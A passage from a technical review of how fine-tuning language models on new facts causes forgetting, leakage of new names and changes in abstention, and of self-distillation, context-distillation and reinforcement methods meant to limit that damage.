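As a made-up example, suppose the answer vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model starts by giving Bergadena a 30% chance of being in Italy and a 10% chance of being in Greece. One training step on Bergadena raises Greece's score for Milan by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \rho$ and lowers Italy's by $0.1 \times 0.3 \times \rho$, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by $0.12\rho$. That is 0.084 with an overlap of 0.7, but only 0.012 for a random identifier with an overlap of 0.1. As the probability the model gives to Bergadena being in Greece approaches 100%, these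 changes shrink toward zero, which fits the finding that the damage levels off once the model has learned the new facts.

Across many new facts the pushes partly cancel. Real answer vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, so teaching the model that some other place is in Peru also nudges Milan's scores for Greece and Italy slightly up or down. Kaplan and colleagues treat these nudges as random. For $M$ new facts, the variance of their total is at most proportional to $\eta^2 S/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and

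$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j^2 = M \times \text{(average squared overlap)}.$$

If $m$ is Italy's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, then

$$P(\text{model forgets Milan}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts, their similarity to the old one and the learning rate, and decrease with how firmly the model holds the old fact. The prediction about firmness agrees with the larger losses among MaybeKnown facts.

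The change from a single step follows exactly if the memory is linear and the keys are fixed. The forgetting formula is only qualitative. It assumes that the nudges follow a bell curve, that every new fact has a different answer, and that none of those answers is also the answer to the old fact. In the experiments, up to a million places shared at most a few hundred countries as answers, and the keys changed. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which of two conditions causes more forgetting.

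The formula gives a good reason to expect similarity to matter, but a developer can't use it with measured similarities to calculate the damage from an update. With the similarities in the table as overlaps, $S$ would be about 200,000 for a million random identifiers (a million times 0.45²) and about 5,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. A likely reason is that the measured similarities include a component common to all of the model's representations, which would overstate the overlap that matters.

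### How much of the habit explanation survives

The results with random identifiers are strong evidence against a habit of guessing regardless of what names look like. But the model could have learned a narrower habit. Every identifier began with "Loc_", so it might have learned to guess about strings of that form while treating ordinary names as before. A guessing habit that spreads to similar-looking questions would produce much the same results as interference, including the graded series.

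The bigger difficulty is that the experiment counted only lost answers, whereas Gao and Schulman predicted more guessing on questions the model can't answer. A tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer wouldn't obviously make the model place Milan outside Italy, so these results don't test that prediction.

Gekhman and colleagues took the losses on relations left out of the new training as a sign of habit. Interference between similar names may not explain those losses either, since it isn't obvious why learning where places are should worsen a model's answers about who founded an organisation.

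Dang and colleagues suggest that similar question wording is another cause. After training a model on reasoning tasks about new people, they tested it on variants of each task. Accuracy fell by about 19% on variants with similar wording and the same meaning, and by 17% on those with similar wording but a different meaning. It fell by only 6–7% on variants with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same. Relations whose questions are worded similarly could therefore spoil each other's answers, even if their subjects have little in common.

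Their explanation is that a model trained on new facts attends less to the name in a question and more to the words around it. In their experiments, attention to the name and accuracy tended to fall together. When they penalized changes in the output of the attention layers, accuracy recovered substantially, both on the affected type of fact and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell further under the penalty even as accuracy recovered, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole cause.

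Dang and colleagues also found that ending the training with a small share of familiar facts restored much of the lost accuracy, even for types of fact that those examples didn't cover. The model must still have stored the recovered facts, so some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to retrieve. Kaplan and colleagues accept that this may be true of their own results.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) comes closer to what Gao and Schulman had in mind, because it measures honesty on questions that have no correct answer. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, made a model much less honest on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises. Only 60 further training steps on data meant to restore honesty reversed much of the decline. This quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to such questions without removing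 its ability to recognise them. However, the experiment didn't compare new facts with familiar ones, so ordinary question-and-answer training may reduce honesty whether or not the facts are new.

Researchers could separate habit from interference by starting with an assistant that reliably declines questions it can't answer. They would fine-tune one copy on familiar facts, one on new facts about name-like places, and one on new facts about random identifiers, using the same number of facts for each. They would then test each copy on old facts and on unanswerable questions, counting false answers and abstentions separately. UnknownBench, which Becker and colleagues used to measure refusals, would suit this test because it pairs answerable questions with ones about false premises and made-up concepts.

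| What the testers count | If new facts teach a habit | If new facts only interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Lost answers to old questions | Little difference between name-like places and identifiers | Many after name-like places, few after identifiers |
| Invented answers to unanswerable questions | More after either kind of new fact than after familiar facts | About the same after all three |

The copy trained on familiar facts is essential because training on any set of plain answers may make a model decline less often. The unanswerable questions should include ordinary names as well as identifiers, to detect a habit limited to one kind of question. A fourth copy could be trained on the new facts plus some "I don't know" examples. If the problem is a habit of answering, these examples should bring back abstentions, though they wouldn't repair a damaged fact about Milan.

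Until someone runs such an experiment, interference is the better-supported explanation for why the model gets wrong what it used to get right, and habit remains a plausible explanation for why it abstains less often.

### Overconfidence that arrives with knowledge

A model can become overconfident before fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each value was overall. Its performance then stalled before it began to learn about individuals.

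At about the time this knowledge appeared, the model began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. To detect this, Zucchet and colleagues compared its predictions with those of an ideal model that knows only the overall frequencies. For a stranger, no model can beat those frequencies on average, and one that does worse must be putting too much confidence in wrong answers. The model was less confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so its confidence still carried some information. Biographies always state the attribute, so this model never had the option of declining to answer. But no one had trained it on questions and answers, so a model can become overconfident without that kind of training.

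Zucchet and colleagues argue that overconfidence slows later learning, because the model has to undo its confident guesses about new people before it can learn the correct facts. When they fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, and it learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but not the initial drop. There was no such collapse when they trained the model further on people who had rarely appeared in its training data, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

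The formula for Bergadena suggests that confident guesses might do extra harm, though Zucchet and colleagues don't test this inference. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 200 countries, the correction almost entirely raises Greece. If it is 90% sure that Bergadena is in Italy, the same step also lowers Italy by nearly as much. Italy's lead over Greece for Milan then shrinks by about $1.9\eta\rho$, compared with $1.0\eta\rho$ in the even case.

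Zucchet and colleagues also concluded that the damage lies mostly in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores its associations. The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a much simpler network with no attention layers, which had memorised 8,192 random pairs, lost its old pairs in much the same way when it learned new ones. This supports interference over the attention explanation of Dang and colleagues. However, Dang and colleagues studied a different case, fine-tuning an already pretrained model to answer questions, which may depend more on how attention processes the question.

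### New facts that leak into other answers

A model can also bring a new fact into unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this *priming*, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next. They used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain truths to scrambled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed into ordinary training data, and then had it complete sentences that shared the keyword's theme but were otherwise unrelated to the text.

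One text described joy as something people associate with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the unrelated sentences:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of}\;\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated sentence})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated sentence})}.$$

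The score is a ratio, so it can be high even when errors are rare. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but will still rarely appear.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training on it. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to leak into unrelated answers, while more probable ones leaked very little. The relationship held among the 110 texts for each keyword, so differences between keywords alone don't explain it. It also held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three appearances of a text were enough to produce it, even when they were spaced 20 training batches apart. The relationship was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

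Leakage across themes, such as a colour word appearing in sentences about jobs, was much smaller. This resembles the interference between Bergadena and Milan, where the push also depends on similarity. But the associative-memory formula doesn't explain the threshold. The push towards a new answer is proportional to one minus its current probability, so it is only about 10% weaker for a word with one chance in ten than for a word with one chance in a thousand. Sun and colleagues considered whether surprising words leak more because the model's probabilities must change further to memorise them. Memorisation and priming rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

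They did find two ways to reduce priming:

- **Stepping-stone rewriting** adds intermediate explanations to the text so that the keyword comes as less of a surprise. Among the texts that had leaked most, it cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama.
- **Ignoring the largest updates** means computing the changes to the weights as usual, discarding the biggest 8% and keeping the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, left memorisation of the text largely intact and didn't harm next-word prediction on Wikipedia.

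For Calder Instruments, a stepping-stone text might describe Pike's departure, the search for a successor and Osei's earlier career before it names him as chief executive. The developer should also ask the updated model who runs several similar companies, since "David Osei" is the sort of improbable answer that could leak into its replies about them.

### Familiar names and the decision to decline

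Interference and priming change which answer a model gives. An update may also change whether it answers at all, by making a name familiar.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Gemma 2 models for signs that they recognise a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, each active on only a few inputs. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One signal was active mostly on known names of all four types, and another mostly on unknown ones. The unknown-name signal was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training cutoff.

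These signals affect whether the model declines. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name signal in the 2-billion-weight chat model produced refusals almost every time. Removing that signal from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced them only slightly, though it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Ferrando and colleagues had found the signals in the model as it was before post-training, so the chat model seems to use an existing mechanism for a new purpose.

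Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, appears to decline questions by default, and signals for known names and known answers switch this default off. They can do this even when the model should decline. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and gave a famous paper that he didn't write. Suppressing the known-name signals strongly enough made it decline instead.

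A model can therefore recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) draws the same distinction from measurements on Bielik, a Polish language model. Even in a model with 1.5 billion weights, internal activity separated famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly, but it didn't show whether the model's statements about a familiar name were reliable.

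An update that mentions a person only briefly may lead a model to make up other facts about them. Before the update, a model asked where David Osei was born may decline to answer because it doesn't recognise him. After training on a press release that gives his name and new job, it may recognise him well enough to stop declining, even though it still hasn't learned where he was born. It would then guess a plausible city.

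That is an inference from separate findings, so its support is indirect. *HalluLens* (2025) tested models with questions about invented businesses and events in real places. Models tended to refuse less and invent more when the place was moderately common than when it was rare or very common. *HalluLens* attributes this to models being least certain of what they know near the edge of their knowledge, which is where a thin update would put Osei. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), refusals were common for obscure names and close to zero for widely recognised ones. Some models in that test never refused, so a familiar name could not make them refuse less.

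It is unclear how large the effect would be. In experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, strengthening the known-name signal had little effect on refusals, whereas *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model's internal activity could suppress abstention as easily as induce it. To test the effect directly, researchers could train a model on the names and jobs of some invented people but not others, then ask for the birthplaces of both groups and compare how often the model makes one up.

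## Fine-tuning methods that hold the model close to its earlier behaviour

If learning about one place changes a model's answers about similar places, a developer can try to prevent this by penalising the model during training for departing from its earlier outputs. Another way is to train the model on answers worded much as it would word them, so that little has to change except the fact. Researchers call both approaches self-distillation.

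### Learning with an earlier copy as a guide

Kaplan and colleagues tested the penalty on the same familiar and new facts as in their forgetting experiments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on familiar facts alone, so that it picks up the question format.
2. Save a copy and freeze its weights. This copy is the *teacher*, and the model that goes on training is the *student*.
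3. Give the student familiar and new facts together. At each token of a training answer, compute the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every possible next token.
4. Adjust the student's weights to make the training answer more probable while keeping its probabilities near the teacher's.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\overline{D_{\text{KL}}(q_\tau \,\|\, p_\tau)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

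$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and the bar means an average over the answer's tokens. The KL divergence is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree and grows as they differ more. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a temperature $\tau$ below 1 sharpens both sets of probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

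With the penalty, Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on held-out old facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models ended at about 95% accuracy on old facts with the penalty and 85–86% without it. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts improved even more (58% compared with 43% in the small model), but the penalty did not improve accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts.

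The student learned new facts slowly and did worst on old ones when its teacher was the original model, perhaps because the penalty also held back its learning of the question format. When copies saved after the first epoch served as teachers, they gave steadily less protection the later they were saved.

Kaplan and colleagues compared the method with four older ones that restrict the weights instead of the outputs. The table shows each method at its best setting.

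| Method | What it does | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No restriction | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | Pulls all weights towards a saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Does the same, but pulls hardest on the weights that matter most to earlier knowledge | 82.6% | 94.8% |
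| LoRA | Trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | Penalises changes in output probabilities | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Elastic weight consolidation was at a disadvantage because it uses the original training data to work out which weights matter, and Kaplan and colleagues had to estimate this from a sample of familiar facts. Strengthening its penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9% but lowered accuracy on new ones to 44.4%.

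The associative-memory account may explain why the weight penalties fall short. They limit the size of a change whether or not it alters the ranking of Italy and Greece as answers for Milan. A further experiment with 10,000 name-like places supports this account. Penalising changes in the probabilities of only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, matching the full penalty, while penalising changes for 76 random tokens had no benefit. The protection therefore comes from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible rival answers.

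### What the penalty does to a replaced fact

The penalty also applies to the new facts, where the teacher is wrong. A simplified calculation shows how the student can learn them anyway. At $\tau = 1$, the two terms of the loss balance when the student gives token $y$ the probability

$$p(y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y=a] + \lambda\,q(y)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $a$ is the training answer and $\mathbf{1}[y=a]$ is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. With $\lambda = 1$, the new answer gets at least half the probability, which is normally enough to put it first.

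This balance works less well for Calder Instruments. Suppose the teacher gives "Pike" a 95% probability and "Osei" almost none, and each name is a single token. The student would settle at about 50% for Osei and 47.5% for Pike. At the temperature Kaplan and colleagues used, the same reasoning gives roughly 63% for Osei and 37% for Pike. The model's top answer would be right, but if it sampled its words with some randomness, as deployed models often do, it would still name Pike in about a third of its replies.

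This prediction comes from the loss, and a real network may not reach the balance exactly. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model lacked, not facts it had to replace. A developer who uses the method to replace facts should sample the same question many times instead of checking only the most probable answer. Dropping the penalty on the tokens that state the replaced fact might also help.

### Ordinary instruction data

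Kaplan and colleagues also repeated their experiment on Alpaca's general instructions with self-distillation, using the same settings. Final accuracy on held-out facts was 85.2%, compared with 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 82% before training. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

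The evidence is limited, though it is consistent with the controlled experiments. The test had only 229 factual questions, so the gap of 5.7 points amounts to 13 answers. The preference scores vary by a point or two between runs, so they show only that self-distillation didn't noticeably harm the responses.

### Training only the attention layers

Kaplan and colleagues also tried freezing most of the network. When they updated only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy on old facts stayed at 93.1%, but accuracy on the new facts was 1.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model had learned the question format and almost nothing else. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same results as updating everything.

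Partial freezing gave intermediate results. Training two of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer let the model learn 24.2% of the new facts, with 88.3% accuracy on the old ones. Training only the third matrix gave 8.6% and 91.8%. Across all these runs, accuracy on old facts fell as the model learned more new ones, so freezing protects old knowledge by limiting how much the model learns.

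Attention-only training is suitable for teaching a style or a format from data that contain new facts by accident, but not for teaching the model new facts, such as those about David Osei. On Alpaca, it kept the most old facts (86.0%), with a somewhat lower preference score of 47.2%. In the larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of its matrices to prevent it.

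### A teacher with the new text in its prompt

An earlier copy of the model can help preserve old answers, but it can't supply new ones unless the developer puts a document containing the new facts, such as a press release, in its prompt. In *context distillation*, the teacher is the model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the model without it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's until the student can answer without the document.

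Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a version in which the student writes the practice answers, seeing only the question. The teacher, which has the source article and a worked answer in its prompt, gives probabilities for each next token of the student's answer, and training adjusts the student's weights to match those probabilities. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Because the student writes the answers, training corrects it on the kind of text it actually produces.

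The new facts came from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, about 200,000 tokens in all, and GPT-5 wrote questions about the articles. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could answer none of these questions before training. An answer counted as strictly correct if every detail was right, and as leniently correct if it contained no false statement, even if it omitted details. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, relied on the facts without naming the event.

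| Method | Strictly correct | Leniently correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Context distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, without the worked answer, strict accuracy fell to 75%, lower than for ordinary fine-tuning. The result for indirect questions is more useful for assessing honesty, since a model that can state a fact but not use it is likely to contradict itself.

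The student can also learn misleading phrases from the teacher. The teacher tends to open with phrases such as "Based on the text...", and the student sometimes copies them when there is no text. A user would reasonably conclude that the model had consulted a source. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these openings by ignoring the first few tokens of each reply during training, which they describe as a workaround.

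Their evidence on forgetting comes from other runs, in which the model was trained on chemistry questions, tool use or medical reasoning. It kept its scores on six general benchmarks much better than with ordinary fine-tuning. It also did better than with a repair from the company Thinking Machines, which distils from the original model after fine-tuning and has been tried on the company's own documents. They don't report the same benchmarks after training on the disaster articles, so the experiment doesn't measure how much learning those facts affected the model's other abilities.

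Context distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model can use what is in its prompt. On the chemistry task, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the 3-billion-parameter model, but seven points better with the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Mixing tokens from informed and uninformed copies

*MixSD* (2026) describes a cheaper method that changes the training answers and leaves the rest of fine-tuning alone. Its premise is that a model forgets when it must imitate text it would hardly ever write. The method therefore has the original model compose the answers, one token at a time, from two prompts. The *expert* prompt contains the question and the correct answer, and the *naive* prompt contains only the question. At position $t$, with the same text so far,

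$$y_t = \begin{cases} \text{a token sampled with the expert prompt} & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda,\\ \text{a token sampled with the naive prompt} & \text{with probability } \lambda.\end{cases}$$

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished answers in the usual way. The model assigned a probability below about 1 in 3,000 to 27–42% of the tokens in reference answers written by others. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the share was 4–8%.

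The main test used invented people, places and organisations. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. General ability is the average score on three mathematics tests, a programming test and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Training | Recall of new facts | General ability | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 43.2 | 68.1 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 99% | 76.4 | 68.8 |
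| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 94% | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 77.5 | 59.9 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 85% | 79.9 | 68.5 |

Most of the benefit in this model comes from letting it write its own answers with the fact in view ($\lambda = 0$). Raising $\lambda$ to 0.7 adds 3.5 points of general ability but lowers recall by 14 points. The trade-off differs by model. In the 1.7-billion-weight version, $\lambda = 0$ did worse than ordinary fine-tuning and mixing was essential, while the 8-billion-weight version at $\lambda = 0.5$ recalled 97% of the facts with no loss of average ability.

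Holding a model near its own style of writing seems to protect its reasoning far more reliably than its knowledge. The average hides this difference, which matters more for honesty. Ordinary fine-tuning did most of its damage in mathematics, where the score on one set of school problems fell from 92.6 to 23.4. On MMLU, the closest of the five tests to factual knowledge, MixSD scored no better than ordinary fine-tuning at $\lambda = 0.7$ and much worse at $\lambda = 0.3$.

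*MixSD* also sorts wrong answers by type. After ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the 1.7-billion-weight model's MMLU errors named irrelevant invented entities from the training data. This is a severe form of the leakage that Sun and colleagues measured. With MixSD, at most 3.4% of errors were of this type, and most errors were coherent but wrong attempts to answer the question.

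One risk of the mixing rule is that the naive prompt may supply the token where the name belongs, so that a training answer about Calder Instruments begins with "Joan". Of the distinct improbable tokens in the reference answers, 81–98% still appear somewhere in the mixed answers, but a developer replacing old facts would be wise to discard any mixed answer that states the old fact.

### When the model never produces the new fact

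A model trained on its own answers gets feedback only on what it writes, and it will almost never write a specific name it hasn't learned. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) examined how this slows learning by teaching a model 64 random codes that appeared only in a document in the teacher's prompt. They varied the length of the codes and the number of possible symbols.

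One obstacle is the direction of the KL divergence. Many methods in which the student writes the text use the *reverse* form, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which weights each token by the student's own probability. The two forms push on the score of token $a$ with gradients

$$\text{reverse: } p_a\left[\log\frac{p_a}{q_a} - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right], \qquad \text{forward: } p_a - q_a.$$

Suppose the student gives "Osei" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the teacher gives it 99%. The forward gradient is about −0.99, and the reverse gradient is about −0.0014 if the student and teacher otherwise rank the alternatives alike. The reverse form's push towards the right name is therefore some 700 times weaker. In the easiest version of the code task, training finished within 100 steps with the forward form but was still improving at step 400 with the reverse form.

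The other obstacle is that mistakes compound. If the code is ABCD and the student begins with X, the teacher's feedback covers only what should follow X, so the student isn't trained to continue from A. Even with the forward form, training on the student's own text collapsed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens, but training on the correct text did not.

This helps explain why Shenfeld and colleagues succeeded where similar methods struggle. They derive their method with the reverse form but found that the forward form worked better in practice, and their answers were mostly short. Similar methods can still teach a model new facts, but they do so slowly. In the *MixSD* experiments, a model that practised on its own answers eventually recalled 100% of the invented facts.

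Cho and colleagues propose having the teacher step in only where the two copies disagree. At each token they compute the forward divergence $\kappa_t$ and turn it into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g_t = 1 - e^{-\kappa_t/\tau}.$$

The next token then comes from a mixture that weights the teacher's probabilities by $g_t$ and the student's by $1-g_t$. The loss mixes the forward and reverse forms in the same proportions. With $\tau = 0.3$, a disagreement of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.15, and a disagreement of 3 gives a gate of almost 1. As the student learns the name, the disagreement shrinks and so does the teacher's weight.

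Llama-3.1-8B was trained separately on each of 20 biomedical papers. Without the paper in its prompt, the model's first answer was correct 12% of the time before training. After training, the figure was 32% for training on its own text with the reverse form, 41% for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and 47% with the gate. The untrained model was correct 73% of the time when the paper was in its prompt. The gate is a clear improvement, but more than half of the updated model's first answers were still not correct.

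### Rewarding correct answers

The same problem is more severe in reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a question several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, none scores above the average and the model has nothing to learn from.

GRIN, the method in *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026), first fine-tunes the model on simple questions and then has it write more varied ones from the documents. In the reinforcement stage, it adds the correct answer to the group of the model's own attempts. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group average. With eight wrong attempts worth 0 and one reference answer worth $R$, the reference answer has an advantage of $\tfrac{8}{9}R$, which pushes the model strongly towards it. The advantage falls to $\tfrac{4}{9}R$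 when four of the eight attempts are right, and to zero when all eight are. A KL penalty at least 50 times the usual strength limits how far the model moves.

The experiments tested Qwen3-4B on facts it lacked and on rewritten articles that contradicted what it had already learned. Accuracy is the average over simple questions, questions that combine several facts and questions that need an inference. The last column gives the share of simple questions for which the old information appeared in at least one of five sampled answers.

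| Training | Facts it lacked | Facts it had to replace | Old belief resurfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 2.3% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the same varied questions | 14.1% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Plain GRPO | 1.8% | 14.2% | 24.9% |
| GRIN | 35.1% | 43.7% | 24.1% |
| None, document in the prompt | 49.3% | 57.5% | 2.5% |

Plain GRPO suppressed old beliefs about as well as GRIN did but taught far fewer new ones. A model can therefore stop saying "Joan Pike" without learning to say "David Osei". Its remaining answers could be refusals or new fabrications, and the test counts both as "neither".

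The training reward also favours guessing. An answer gets 0.5 for following the required format, up to 0.5 for overlapping with the reference wording, and 1 for including the key fact. A well-formatted "I don't know" therefore scores little more than 0.5, while a guess could score 2. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of incentive for confabulation. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the model guessed more after training, or whether it kept its other knowledge.

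### How much the settings matter

These methods differ in who writes the practice text, whether the teacher stays fixed, and which form of KL divergence they use. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) varied all three in 1,200 training runs on two models. Its five tasks taught skills and rules, such as doing arithmetic in base nine without being told to, and none taught new facts.

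When a task contradicted what the model already did, training on text written by the teacher gave a median of 8 points higher accuracy than training on text written by the student, and scores on general benchmarks fell almost no further. On other tasks, the choice of text made little difference. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's more quickly improved results up to a point, which varied by task, and then made them worse. With the fastest-moving teacher, one of the models ended no better than before training.

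The form of KL divergence mattered least overall, whereas Cho and colleagues found it decisive. This is probably because a model already gives some probability to the steps of an unfamiliar calculation but almost none to an arbitrary name. Settings that work for teaching skills may therefore fail for teaching facts. Replacing Pike with Osei involves both an unguessable name and a contradiction, and each is a reason to let the teacher write at least part of the text.

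Zuin and colleagues also found that models learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks, although the other papers can give a different impression. But ordinary fine-tuning also usually lowered scores on general benchmarks by 3 to 21 points. Most forms of self-distillation preserved more of the model's general ability for the same amount learned.

### What the experiments say about honesty

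Retained ability is easier to measure than honesty, and the main results of these papers lean towards it.

| Paper | Evidence on false or inconsistent answers | Evidence on retained ability |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Old questions the model no longer answers correctly | Quality of responses to instructions |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Answers about the new facts that contain a false statement | Six benchmarks, after skill training only |
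| *MixSD* | Invented entities that leak into unrelated answers | Five benchmarks |
| Cho and colleagues | Accuracy on the new documents only | Not part of the main results |
| Hou and colleagues | Old beliefs that resurface in repeated answers | None |
| Zuin and colleagues | None beyond task accuracy | Five benchmarks |

Two of the benchmark suites include TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but their overall scores are averages that also include tests of reasoning and instruction-following. None of the main results separates abstentions from false answers or compares the models' confidence with their accuracy.

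Self-distillation may not preserve a model's willingness to decline, because the penalty of Kaplan and colleagues acts only on the questions in the training set, all of which have answers. Their teacher has also already been trained for an epoch to answer plainly. Nothing in the loss directly holds the model to its earlier behaviour on an unanswerable question, such as one about Joan Pike's severance pay. A developer could add unanswerable questions to the training set and apply only the penalty to them, with the original assistant as teacher. It is not known whether this would preserve the abstentions, but a small experiment could settle it.

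## Continued pretraining on new documents

Self-distillation can limit the damage from an update, but it does not supply the new facts. Most organisations have these facts in documents rather than question-and-answer pairs, and continued pretraining trains the model directly on those documents.

Models often memorise documents during continued pretraining without becoming able to answer questions about them. Continued pretraining can also undo the training that turned the model into an assistant. It might still seem safer for honesty, because plain documents don't train a model to answer every question.

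### The procedure

For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}).$$

Continued pretraining weights every token equally in the loss. In a 500-token press release about David Osei, perhaps ten tokens link him to his new job. The rest mostly teach the model other things, such as how Calder Instruments words its announcements.

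Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, so the developer raises the rate again to let the model learn, then lowers it so that the weights settle. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) raised the rate to 0.000005 over the first 5% of training, then lowered it along a cosine curve. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) used so little text that one pass often took fewer than 15 training steps. It got its best results by raising the rate to 0.00005 over the whole first pass and lowering it over the whole second pass.

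Developers usually mix in old data to protect what the model already knows, a practice called *replay*. Yang and colleagues gave each batch a 10% chance of coming from RedPajama, a public collection of general pretraining text, rather than from the new documents. Many companies don't release their models' pretraining data, so outside developers have to use a substitute such as RedPajama.

The developer also has to decide whether to train on the new documents before or after post-training. Yang and colleagues trained a base model, Llama 3 8B, on documents and then post-trained it on 250 million tokens of conversations. Starting from a finished assistant avoids that second step but risks damaging the assistant's behaviour. Outside developers often have little choice but to start from an assistant, because they lack the data that the model's maker used for post-training.

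### Memorising a document without being able to use it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed why training a model on a document, even many times, may not give it usable knowledge. They invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, so a correct answer in the test had to come from a biography.

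With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly and still failed most of the test. A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times did no better. What helped was variety:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
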